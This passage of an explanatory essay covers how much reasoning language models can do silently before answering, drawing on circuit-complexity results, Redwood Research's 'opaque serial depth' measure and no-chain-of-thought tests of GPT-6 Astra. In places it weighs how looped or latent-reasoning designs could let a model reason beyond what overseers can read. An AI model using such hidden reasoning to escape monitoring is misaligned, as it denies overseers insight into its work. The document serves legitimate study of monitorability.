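Thinking made the original model almost useless at this task, because it had learned to solve problems, not to predict how someone else's text continues. After training, thinking raised accuracy 3 to 4 percentage points above what the original model achieved without thinking, about the same gain as switching to a 32-billion-parameter model.

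So thinking corrected, on net, about 1 in 25 to 1 in 30 predictions of uncertain tokens in mathematical text. The share of all tokens must be smaller, unless thinking also corrected many predictions where the model was already confident. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a thought that raises the probability of the true token from 5% to 30% saves 2.6 bits but doesn't change the results in this table if another token is still the top choice.

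Some of the improvement may come from training on competition mathematics rather than from thinking, since the original model in the table did not have that training. A better comparison would train another copy on the same text without thoughts and measure its immediate predictions. Dong and colleagues trained such a copy but tested it on solving problems instead. Its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, while that of the copy trained with thoughts rose to 56.3%.

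Their example of a thought also shows how little of this has to be derivation. The text is a lesson on calculating the length of a vector, and the model generates "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates for the next word after "we can go over some". Even in this lesson, mathematics can't determine which word comes next, so the model has to predict what the author is likely to write, which is a forecast of a reported result.

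Related methods change the reward or the length of the prediction. *RLP* (2025) rewards each thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the next token, which is the quantity in the formula above. A slowly updated copy of the model provides the prediction without the thought, so the gain can be measured at any token of ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason before predicting a whole segment of text, which suits conclusions because they usually take more than one token to state.

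*Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains the model in stages to work without written thoughts, ending with ordinary next-token prediction, much as Deng and colleagues removed the written steps of multiplication. If any gain remained after the last stage, the model would be doing in its forward pass what it had previously done in written thoughts. That would show that ordinary text contains derivations a network can learn to do silently once it has help getting started.

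### A measurement for conclusion-first passages

Neither Zelikman and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report a separate gain for conclusion-first passages. Their results make it likely that thinking helps with a small share of difficult tokens, but don't show how many of those tokens belong to conclusions that come before their reasons. Thinking might help a lot in predicting a theorem printed above its proof and hardly at all in predicting a headline.

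The following experiment would measure it:

1. Collect abstracts, news stories, court judgments, theorems and answer keys from after the model's training data ended.
2. Mark the words that state each result, and have people label the result as derivable from the earlier text, partly derivable or reported.
3. Measure the model's total loss on those words when it predicts them immediately. Call this L₀.
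4. Measure the loss again after the model has written a thought, using the average probability over many thoughts. Call this L₁.
5. Measure the loss once more with the justification moved in front of the result. Call this L₂.

L₀ − L₁ is how much thinking reduces the loss, and L₀ − L₂ is how much seeing the justification first would reduce it. Suppose the loss on a court's ruling is 0.9 bits when the model predicts it immediately, 0.6 bits after thinking and 0.1 bits after reading the court's reasons. Thinking then reduces the loss by 0.3 bits, which is 38% of the 0.8-bit reduction from reading the reasons. For a good reasoner, this share should be close to 100% for the answer to a sum and very low for the result of a vote.

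The moved justification may state the result outright, so sentences such as "We therefore hold that the search was unlawful" would have to be removed before measuring L₂. The experiment also needs to compare conclusions with ordinary tokens from the same documents that had the same initial loss, because a large gain on conclusions might otherwise only reflect that they are hard to predict. Thoughts taken from other documents would control for the effect of having more text in the context.

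A small gain from thinking could mean that nothing in the earlier text determined the result, or that the model had already derived it silently. To tell which, researchers could change one fact in the earlier text so that a different result follows, and see whether the immediate prediction changes too. For example, if a contract requires a tenant to give 60 days' notice and the tenant gave 45, changing the 60 to 30 should reverse the ruling. If the model's immediate predictions follow many such changes in cases it has never seen, it is using the facts that decide the result, but if it keeps predicting a win for the landlord, it is relying on how such cases usually end.

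## What a network can compute before its first answer token

Deciding the tenant's case takes one comparison of the notice given with the notice required. Other conclusions take a long chain of steps, each using the result of the last. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of these steps before it has to start writing its answer.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and a text lists three swaps by position: 1 with 4, 4 with 2, and 2 with 5. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, from position 1 to 4 to 2 to its final position, 5.

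Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layer below computed, at the same token or at earlier ones. Each step in a chain of dependent computations therefore needs another layer, however many tokens the chain spans. With 1,000 swaps instead of three, a 60-layer network has far more positions to compute in, but the chain can still pass through only 60 layers.

Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit because each token the model produces becomes input to the next forward pass. If the model writes the ball's position after every swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the last position written. Over 1,000 swaps, the computation runs through 60,000 layers in sequence.

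The silent network could use fewer than one layer per swap by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs. Each pair is equivalent to a single rearrangement of the cups, and neighbouring rearrangements can be combined in the same way. This turns 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. A 60-layer network might therefore follow a very long list silently, if it had learned this method. But the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same, so the method must fail on a long enough list.

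### What theorists have proved

The relevant class is TC0, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and switches on if enough of them are on.

Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0, according to earlier work that Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. This holds even with ideal parameters, provided that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought put them inside TC0.

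NC1 is a class of problems for circuits whose gates read two inputs each and whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as rounds of pairwise combining do. The five-cup problem is one of the hardest in NC1, in the sense that if it were in TC0, everything else in NC1 would be too. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody had proved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. (With four cups or fewer, a fixed-depth method exists.)

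Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much power written steps add.

| Written steps for n tokens of input | Proved | Out of reach if an unproved assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solves only problems in TC0 | Following five cups, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n | Solves only problems in L, which need very little memory | Finding whether a route exists through one-way streets, if L ≠ NL |
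| About n | Can run any finite-state machine, including one that follows the cups | Parsing some context-free languages, if parsing takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Solves exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers solve in polynomial time | No assumption needed: everything outside P |

The positive results in the last two rows apply to an idealised transformer with small changes to its attention and normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved them by having the transformer write one token for each move of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer can then use these earlier tokens to compute the machine's position on its tape and the last symbol the machine wrote there.

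Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without it. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that chain of thought also lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew.

A network that writes enough steps before answering can solve some problems that it can't solve by answering immediately, even if all the unproved assumptions are false. By Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, a computer can compute the network's immediate answer in roughly n² time, and by the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, some problems in P take longer. But this advantage comes from the total amount of computation, so it doesn't show that following the cups requires writing.

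All these results concern what some choice of parameters could compute. Training may not find those parameters, as the path-finding experiments showed.

### The unproved assumptions in December 2026

AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the separation of TC0 from NC1 still seems to be open. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7, and none of their titles indicates such a result. The November results that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* concern other questions, including an algebraic problem related to P versus NP. P versus NP itself was still open on December 3, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not separate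 TC0 from NC1, because both classes lie inside P.

Two of the new results bear on assumptions in the table but don't settle them. One of the October papers proves that random choices add no power to L, which leaves open whether L equals NL. In November, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The fastest parsing methods that Merrill and Sabharwal cite take about as long as matrix multiplication, so they still need more than n² time (about n^2.25), though a different method could be faster.

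OpenAI's models also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. None of the results above depends on that hypothesis.

If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the theorems would no longer give a reason to think that a transformer can't track five cups through a list of swaps of any length, even though its number of layers would still be fixed.

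### Opaque serial depth

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they give no figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose such a figure, opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a system can perform without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

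The calculation breaks the network down into operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one round. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because four pairs become four sums, then two, then one. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds.

The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a shallow circuit could do almost any calculation with an enormous lookup table. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their longest context, these range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

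*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a version of opaque serial depth with a more specific rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, a step counts as readable if it outputs ordinary text tokens that the model first learned to use by imitating human-made material. The tokens still count if later training makes the chain of thought hard to follow. This lets a developer calculate the depth before training a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand what the model writes.

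Redwood Research also allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several under the earlier definition. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound for the same network. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated using the same rules.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research's estimate is

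depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the network keeps for each token between layers, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the rounds of addition in each layer. Three of the sums run over the hidden size, one over the somewhat larger middle part of the layer, and one over all the tokens in the context. The 17 covers a shorter sum inside each attention head, the extra size of the middle part, and several smaller operations.

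In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86. The whole network has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160.

| Change to this model | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Context eight times as long (1,048,576 tokens) | 5,340 |
| Hidden size twice as large (16,384) | 5,400 |
| Twice as many layers (120) | 10,320 |

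A much longer problem therefore adds almost nothing to the depth available for solving it. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can perform up to about 5.16 million operations in sequence, but the opaque depth stays at 5,160 because any longer chain of operations passes through the written text.

Most of these 5,160 operations are rounds of addition inside a single layer, so the count overstates the number of reasoning steps. The same formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,100. Roger, who predicted in 2022 that limited serial steps would hold back immediate answers, put the figure for GPT-3 at about 400, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. Roger's figure is lower because it counts larger operations as single steps.

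Depth is also an upper limit, and a network may use little of it. By this formula, Deng and colleagues' 12-layer network had a depth of about 800 both when it learned to multiply without writing out the steps and when training on answers alone failed to teach it to multiply.

The measure can also overstate what a network can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, has 61 layers, each containing two repetitive normalisation procedures with a depth of about 100. Across all layers, these procedures add about 12,200 to the total, although each one processes only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its definition.

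Redwood Research found no open-weight chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and expects depth to double only every three or four years if current trends continue. Researchers disagree about whether such numbers are low enough to be reassuring. The post on GreaterWrong quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who had asked experts in circuit complexity about this. They agreed that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low, and Irving called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The cups example supports that view, since 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps. The limit matters more for problems with no known way of combining steps in parallel. One is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a long list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". Another, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain.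 Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no low-depth circuit of reasonable size solves these problems in general.

### Why filler tokens add mostly parallel work

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. The network runs all its layers at every dot and can use the results at later tokens. But each dot is the same whatever the network computes there, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Even with a thousand dots, a chain of dependent steps can pass through only 60 layers. In Redwood Research's formula, dots matter only because they lengthen the context. Using them to double the number of tokens raises the figure for each layer from 86 to 87.

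In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain why the theoretical limit also remains. If the number of dots grows at most polynomially with the input length, the matching circuit gets wider, but its depth stays fixed and its size stays polynomial, so the problem remains in TC0. This part of the argument relies on no unproved assumption.

Dots can still help with problems that split into many independent parts. Pfau and colleagues used a version of 3SUM, in which the model has to say whether any three items in a list cancel out. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. With dots, the network can divide up the work:

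1. In one layer, each dot adds up a different pair of items.
2. In the next layer, each dot checks whether any third item cancels its sum.
3. The answer token checks whether any dot found a match.

The method takes three stages for a list of any length, provided there are enough dots. Pfau and colleagues conjectured that transformers without filler can't solve the problem for long lists. Their small four-layer model solved it perfectly with dots and did poorly without them, even with five times as much training.

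Dots can also help when a network is told what to do with the input only after reading it. In another of their tasks, the last token of the question revealed how to decode all the numbers before it, so the network could not start decoding them as it read. Repeating the numbers afterwards gave it new positions in which to decode them. A network faces a similar problem when it reads a document before the question about it.

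Learning to use filler was difficult. Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot examples with written solutions that split the work into independent parts. The model did not learn to use dots from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Most human explanations have dependent steps, so ordinary text probably gives little training in using filler.

A stock phrase such as "After careful consideration of the evidence, we find that" can in principle serve as filler, just as dots can, by giving a network extra positions to compute in before it predicts a finding. These positions could help the network compare many pieces of evidence at once, but would hardly lengthen the chain of reasoning it can complete.

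### Looped transformers

Looping increases the serial depth itself. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and each pass starts from the output of the previous one. Running the whole network k times multiplies its serial depth by k. Running the 60-layer model twice gives a serial depth of 10,320, the same as an ordinary 120-layer model.

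A small open-weight model, Nanbeige 4.2, works this way. According to Raschka, who writes explanations of model architectures, it runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 layers in effect. It stores no more parameters than a 22-layer model but needs nearly twice as much computation. Its developers found that further passes hardly improved the model and made training much slower.

A model with a fixed number of loops still has a fixed depth and stays in TC0. The theoretical limit changes only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. For the five cups, adding about one loop each time the list of swaps doubled in length would be enough.

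Looping might also make some silent derivations easier to learn. A looped network uses the same parameters on every pass, which biases it toward repeating one operation. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, that bias would leave far fewer candidate solutions to search.

Other designs can increase depth much more. In continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by 1,000, to about 5.16 million for the 60-layer model, and produce no readable text.

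### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Around the start of September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses looping. According to Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*), OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This implies Astra loops some of its layers.

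The public statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as quoted in the GreaterWrong post, confirms only that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". It doesn't mention looping. The post's author guesses three or four loops. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number of layers. Redwood Research thinks that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

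Kahn writes that looping saves computing power, while Raschka writes that it uses more. They may be making different comparisons. A second pass through the same layers always takes extra computation, but a small looped model could still use less than a larger ordinary model that performs equally well.

Raschka also disputes the claim that looping hides a model's chain of thought. Looping adds computation before each token, as extra layers would. The model can still write out its reasoning, though it may need to write less of it.

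Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a different concern, that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI had set low for now. An ordinary network can't gain layers after training, but some looped networks can run more passes than they usually did in training. The GreaterWrong post cites Huginn, a research model trained mostly with about 32 loops that could make use of 64 when tested. With a model like that, a developer could double the room for silent derivation by changing a setting.

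## How well current models answer without written steps

Serial depth limits how much a network can work out before its first answer token. To measure how much models actually work out, researchers give them hard questions and let them write only the answer. Scores on such tests have risen fast. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, correctly answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems without written steps. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77% on what appears to be the same set.

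### Forcing an immediate answer

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 21 models on two sets of problems. A computer program generated the first set, 3,000 arithmetic expressions that each combine six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. One example is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means "divide and round down". The innermost product is −805. Dividing it by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, so the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Because the expressions are random, a model can't have memorised the answers.

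The second set has 907 competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils, about 250 from Hungarian high-school contests, and about 40 from a recent university-run tournament. Opus 4.5 correctly answered how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but not how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11.

Greenblatt instructed the models to answer immediately with only a number, and showed them ten other problems, each followed by just a number, before the real one. For the Claude models, Greenblatt also started the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to write the number next. The other models didn't allow this, so Greenblatt put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead. Their scores therefore depend more on whether they followed the instruction, and Ariel and colleagues found that models often don't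 follow such instructions.

### Checking for memorised answers

Competition problems are widely available online, often with their solutions. Greenblatt first tried three well-known sources: the MATH benchmark and past problems from two American contests, the AMC and the AIME. Answering immediately, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of these right, and it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that derives its answers should do worse as problems get harder, so Greenblatt concluded that Opus 4.5 had memorised many of the answers, and he excluded these sources.

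On the 907 problems Greenblatt used instead, accuracy fell smoothly as estimated difficulty rose, including within each of the three sources. Most of the problems came from documents that didn't show the answer next to the question, and the tournament took place after the model's training data ended. Greenblatt still thinks some problems probably appear in the training text together with their answers. These checks make it unlikely that memorised answers account for most of the score, but they can't exclude a smaller effect, such as help from very similar problems.

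Errors in the answer key could also distort the scores, since Opus 4.5 extracted the problems from PDF files with little checking. But when Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it got 90.6% of all the problems and 97.6% of the easier ones right, so the key must be mostly correct. Written reasoning raised the model's score from 45% to 90.6%.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

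Greenblatt then gave the models extra tokens to read between the problem and the answer. Adding a count from 1 to 300 after the problem raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Stating the problem five times had the same effect. On the arithmetic set, stating the problem ten times instead of once raised accuracy from 46% to 60%.

Most of the gain in arithmetic accuracy came from the first few statements of the problem. Accuracy was 55% with two statements, 58.5% with three, and about 60% with anywhere from five to forty. More filler helped only up to a point. Counting to 100 raised arithmetic accuracy from 47% to 59%, but counting to 1,000 raised it only to 55.5%.

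A reader suggested that the prompt might simply be signalling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this on the competition problems with four more versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | Opus 4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler, with an explanation that it gives extra space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
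| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The benefit comes from the tokens themselves and hardly depends on their content, since rows of dots gave 50% and 300 words of dummy Latin gave 51%.

Older and weaker models mostly gained nothing from repetition. The arithmetic scores in the next table come from a separate run, so those for Opus 4.5 differ slightly from the ones above.

| Model | Competition, stated once | Stated five times | Arithmetic, stated once | Stated ten times |
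|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain, going from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler. In an extreme case, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

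Like rows of dots, both methods give the network more positions to work in but don't increase the number of sequential steps it can complete. A commenter pointed out that repetition also lets the network reread the early parts of a problem after it has read the whole problem. When it first reads "the probability that both marbles are red", it has no information about what the question will ask.

It is surprising that the models can use filler at all, because Pfau and colleagues had to train their small model on specially constructed examples before it could. Greenblatt called the ability very basic "meta-cognition", since the network has to select what to compute at positions where the text doesn't indicate it, but later agreed that the word needed more caveats. The gains might be limited to arithmetic. Many of the competition problems need only simple algebra followed by a calculation, and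 the extra positions could be helping only with the calculation.

### Converting accuracy into human time

A rise from 45% to 51% is hard to compare with a rise from 21% to 26%, because the two models may be solving different problems. Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into a time horizon, the length of problem, in human solving time, that a model gets right half the time. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each problem would take the median AIME qualifier, a strong high-school student who has done well enough in an earlier contest to sit the AIME. A curve fitted to the results then gives the horizon. In its usual form,

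P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where t is the human time for the problem, h is the horizon, and a is how steeply accuracy falls as problems get longer. If h is 4 minutes and a is 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute problems, 50% of four-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute ones.

When the prompt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times of 3 to 4 minutes. For models capable enough to benefit from repetition, repeating the problem lengthened the horizon by a roughly constant factor of about 1.3, or 0.4 doublings.

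A language model estimated how long students would take on these problems, and no students were timed. Greenblatt considers the estimates unreliable below half a minute. If every estimate were too long by the same factor, the horizon would be too long by that factor, but comparisons between models would not change.

### GPT-6 Astra

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports tests on 37 benchmarks in which Astra had to answer immediately, without chain of thought (CoT). The researchers told the model not to plan or verify and to give the final answer "as the very first token" of its reply. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens on any question. The table compares some of Astra's scores with earlier scores for GPT-5.5.

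| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| GSM1k (primary-school word problems) | 84% | 97% |
| Multi-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
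| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The competition mathematics benchmark is probably Greenblatt's. It is labeled "ryan_math" in the data, after Greenblatt's first name, and has 897 problems, which is 907 minus the ten used as examples in the prompt.

Astra followed lookup chains of up to ten links without a mistake. Large models have many more than ten layers, so this score is compatible with the number of layers limiting how many dependent steps a model can take. Earlier models also had enough layers for such chains but failed on many of them.

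Grid puzzles improved much less. To fill one cell of a Sudoku, a solver may first have to rule out values in many other cells. Shah and colleagues' small Sudoku model learned to do some of this elimination silently, but only a little at a time between written results. A model that answers immediately has no such results to build on.

Two differences between the test runs may favour Astra slightly. Astra was given a new system prompt, which the researchers found helped to elicit immediate answers. It also answered each question once, while GPT-5.5's scores are averages over eight attempts. The researchers don't think either difference matters much, and a change in the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain a jump from 28% to 92%.

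Filler tokens helped Astra more than they had helped Opus 4.5. Its score on competition mathematics rose by 2 percentage points with ten filler tokens, 9.5 with a hundred and 12.4 with five hundred, which brought it to about 89.5%. If the problems are Greenblatt's, Astra with filler tokens did about as well as Opus 4.5 did with 12,000 tokens of written reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was at most 4 points, and on a numerical strategy task, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

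These results count against Roger's 2022 forecast that people answering multiple-choice maths questions on instinct would beat language models answering immediately until roughly the arrival of AGI. The competition problems aren't multiple-choice, and the test had no human participants. But a typical problem in the set takes a strong student minutes to solve on paper, so people answering on instinct seem very unlikely to score near 77%.

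### An estimate that depends on invented benchmarks

The same researchers guess that Astra's horizon across all kinds of task is 15 to 40 minutes of human time. They needed an unusual assumption to estimate this, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and few of the questions would take a person more than an hour or two. When a model gets almost every question right, the data can't show the task length at which its accuracy would fall to 50%.

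Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the middle estimate was 7.2 hours, with a range from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. They then added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour.

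A reader asked what evidence supported the zeros, since the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict them. The curve's parameters strengthen the objection. With a horizon of 2.5 hours and the fitted slope of 0.276, the formula above predicts that Astra would immediately solve about 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. That prediction seems absurd, which supports the researchers' reply that the original curve is uninformative when a model has mastered so many of the tests. But rejecting the curve doesn't show that the right number is zero, especially for two-hour tasks, where the same curve predicts a little over 50%. Even after the researchers added the zeros, the new curve predicted about 26% at two hours.

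The researchers also argued that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as KenKen and Sudoku, and would presumably score zero on much longer versions. This is plausible for puzzles but less obvious for a two-hour task in a field where Astra is strong.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives results for other versions of the assumption:

| Hypothetical benchmarks scored at zero | Middle estimate | Range |
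|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, starting at 2 hours | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

The middle estimate changes by a factor of more than 30, but the lower end of the range stays between 6 and 13 minutes. So the data support a horizon of at least several minutes, and the upper end depends almost entirely on the assumption. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes, with a range of under 1 minute to 62 minutes. Because the ranges are this wide, the individual benchmark scores are better evidence of progress than the horizons.

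The result is much more stable when the required success rate is higher. The tasks that Astra gets right 80% of the time take a person about 1 minute according to the original curve and 1.5 minutes with the ten invented benchmarks. Adding six benchmarks that require longer answers changes these figures only to 1.1 and 1.8 minutes.

The horizon also varies widely between tasks. Sixteen benchmarks had a wide enough spread of scores for the researchers to calculate a separate horizon for each. These horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours, with a median of about 4 minutes. The horizon for competition mathematics was 24 minutes.

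The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra only on mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's estimate as 30.9 minutes, about three doublings from the 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The institute warned that contamination (test problems in the training data) may have inflated the result.

### Questions that chain several facts

Subramani suspected contamination too, because horizons for immediate answers had been doubling about once a year and a sudden jump to 30 minutes looked more like memory than reasoning. So Subramani wrote new questions that require several facts in a row, and asked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer with a single word. The system again reported no reasoning tokens. Subramani's LessWrong post omits the answers to keep them out of future models' training data.

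One question starts from a flag with a red disc on a white field. The model has to identify the country, its national drink and the grain used to make it, then name the best-known physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in one.

Another question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the four versions of the question identify that city less and less directly.

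| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The last row is the most informative. Adding Einstein's birthplace to the chain lowered accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra can surely recall that fact, so adding it should have barely lowered accuracy if each fact carried a separate risk of error. The drop is what one would expect if the network sometimes ran out of layers before reaching the end of the chain. The samples are small (50 attempts for the Ulm version and 20 for the Einstein version), but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

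Both models failed every time on a cipher. The prompt gave one coded phrase with its solution and asked the model to decode another. Each letter of the message becomes two letters whose positions in the alphabet average to its own, so "oy" (15 and 25) stands for "t" (20). To answer without written steps, a model would have to discover this rule from the example and apply it silently.

Subramani wrote 24 prompts, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can chain four or five facts, some fairly obscure, while Sol can chain two or three. The tests weren't systematic, and Subramani picked the examples above as instructive. Astra may also skip some steps. It could get from the flag to rice because Japan, sake and rice often appear together, without first identifying the drink.

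According to Subramani, someone who knew the facts could answer any of the element questions in under two minutes. Astra fails most attempts at the longest one, yet it solves half of a set of mathematics problems that would take a good student about 24 minutes. The time a person needs is a poor guide to how many dependent steps a question requires. A long calculation may contain many parts that a network can do in parallel, while a chain of facts that a person could follow quickly has to be worked through in order.

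The results on the lookup benchmark and the element questions also seem to conflict, since Astra managed ten links in the lookup benchmark but often failed at fewer in the element questions. This is probably because the links are stored in different places. The lookup benchmark puts them in the prompt, where attention can fetch each one directly. The element questions rely on facts stored in the parameters, which may be available only at certain layers. If the network identifies the required fact after those layers have run, it can no longer retrieve it.

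### What could have produced the gains

If conclusion-first text rewards silent derivation, models trained on a great deal of it should become good at answering immediately, and they have. But several other causes would produce the same scores, and the developers changed more than one thing between models. OpenAI, for example, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model.

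Larger models may answer better without written steps because they can store more facts and carry out more operations in parallel. If they also have more layers, they can complete longer chains of steps. Raschka argues that increasing a model's size would have the same effect as looping.

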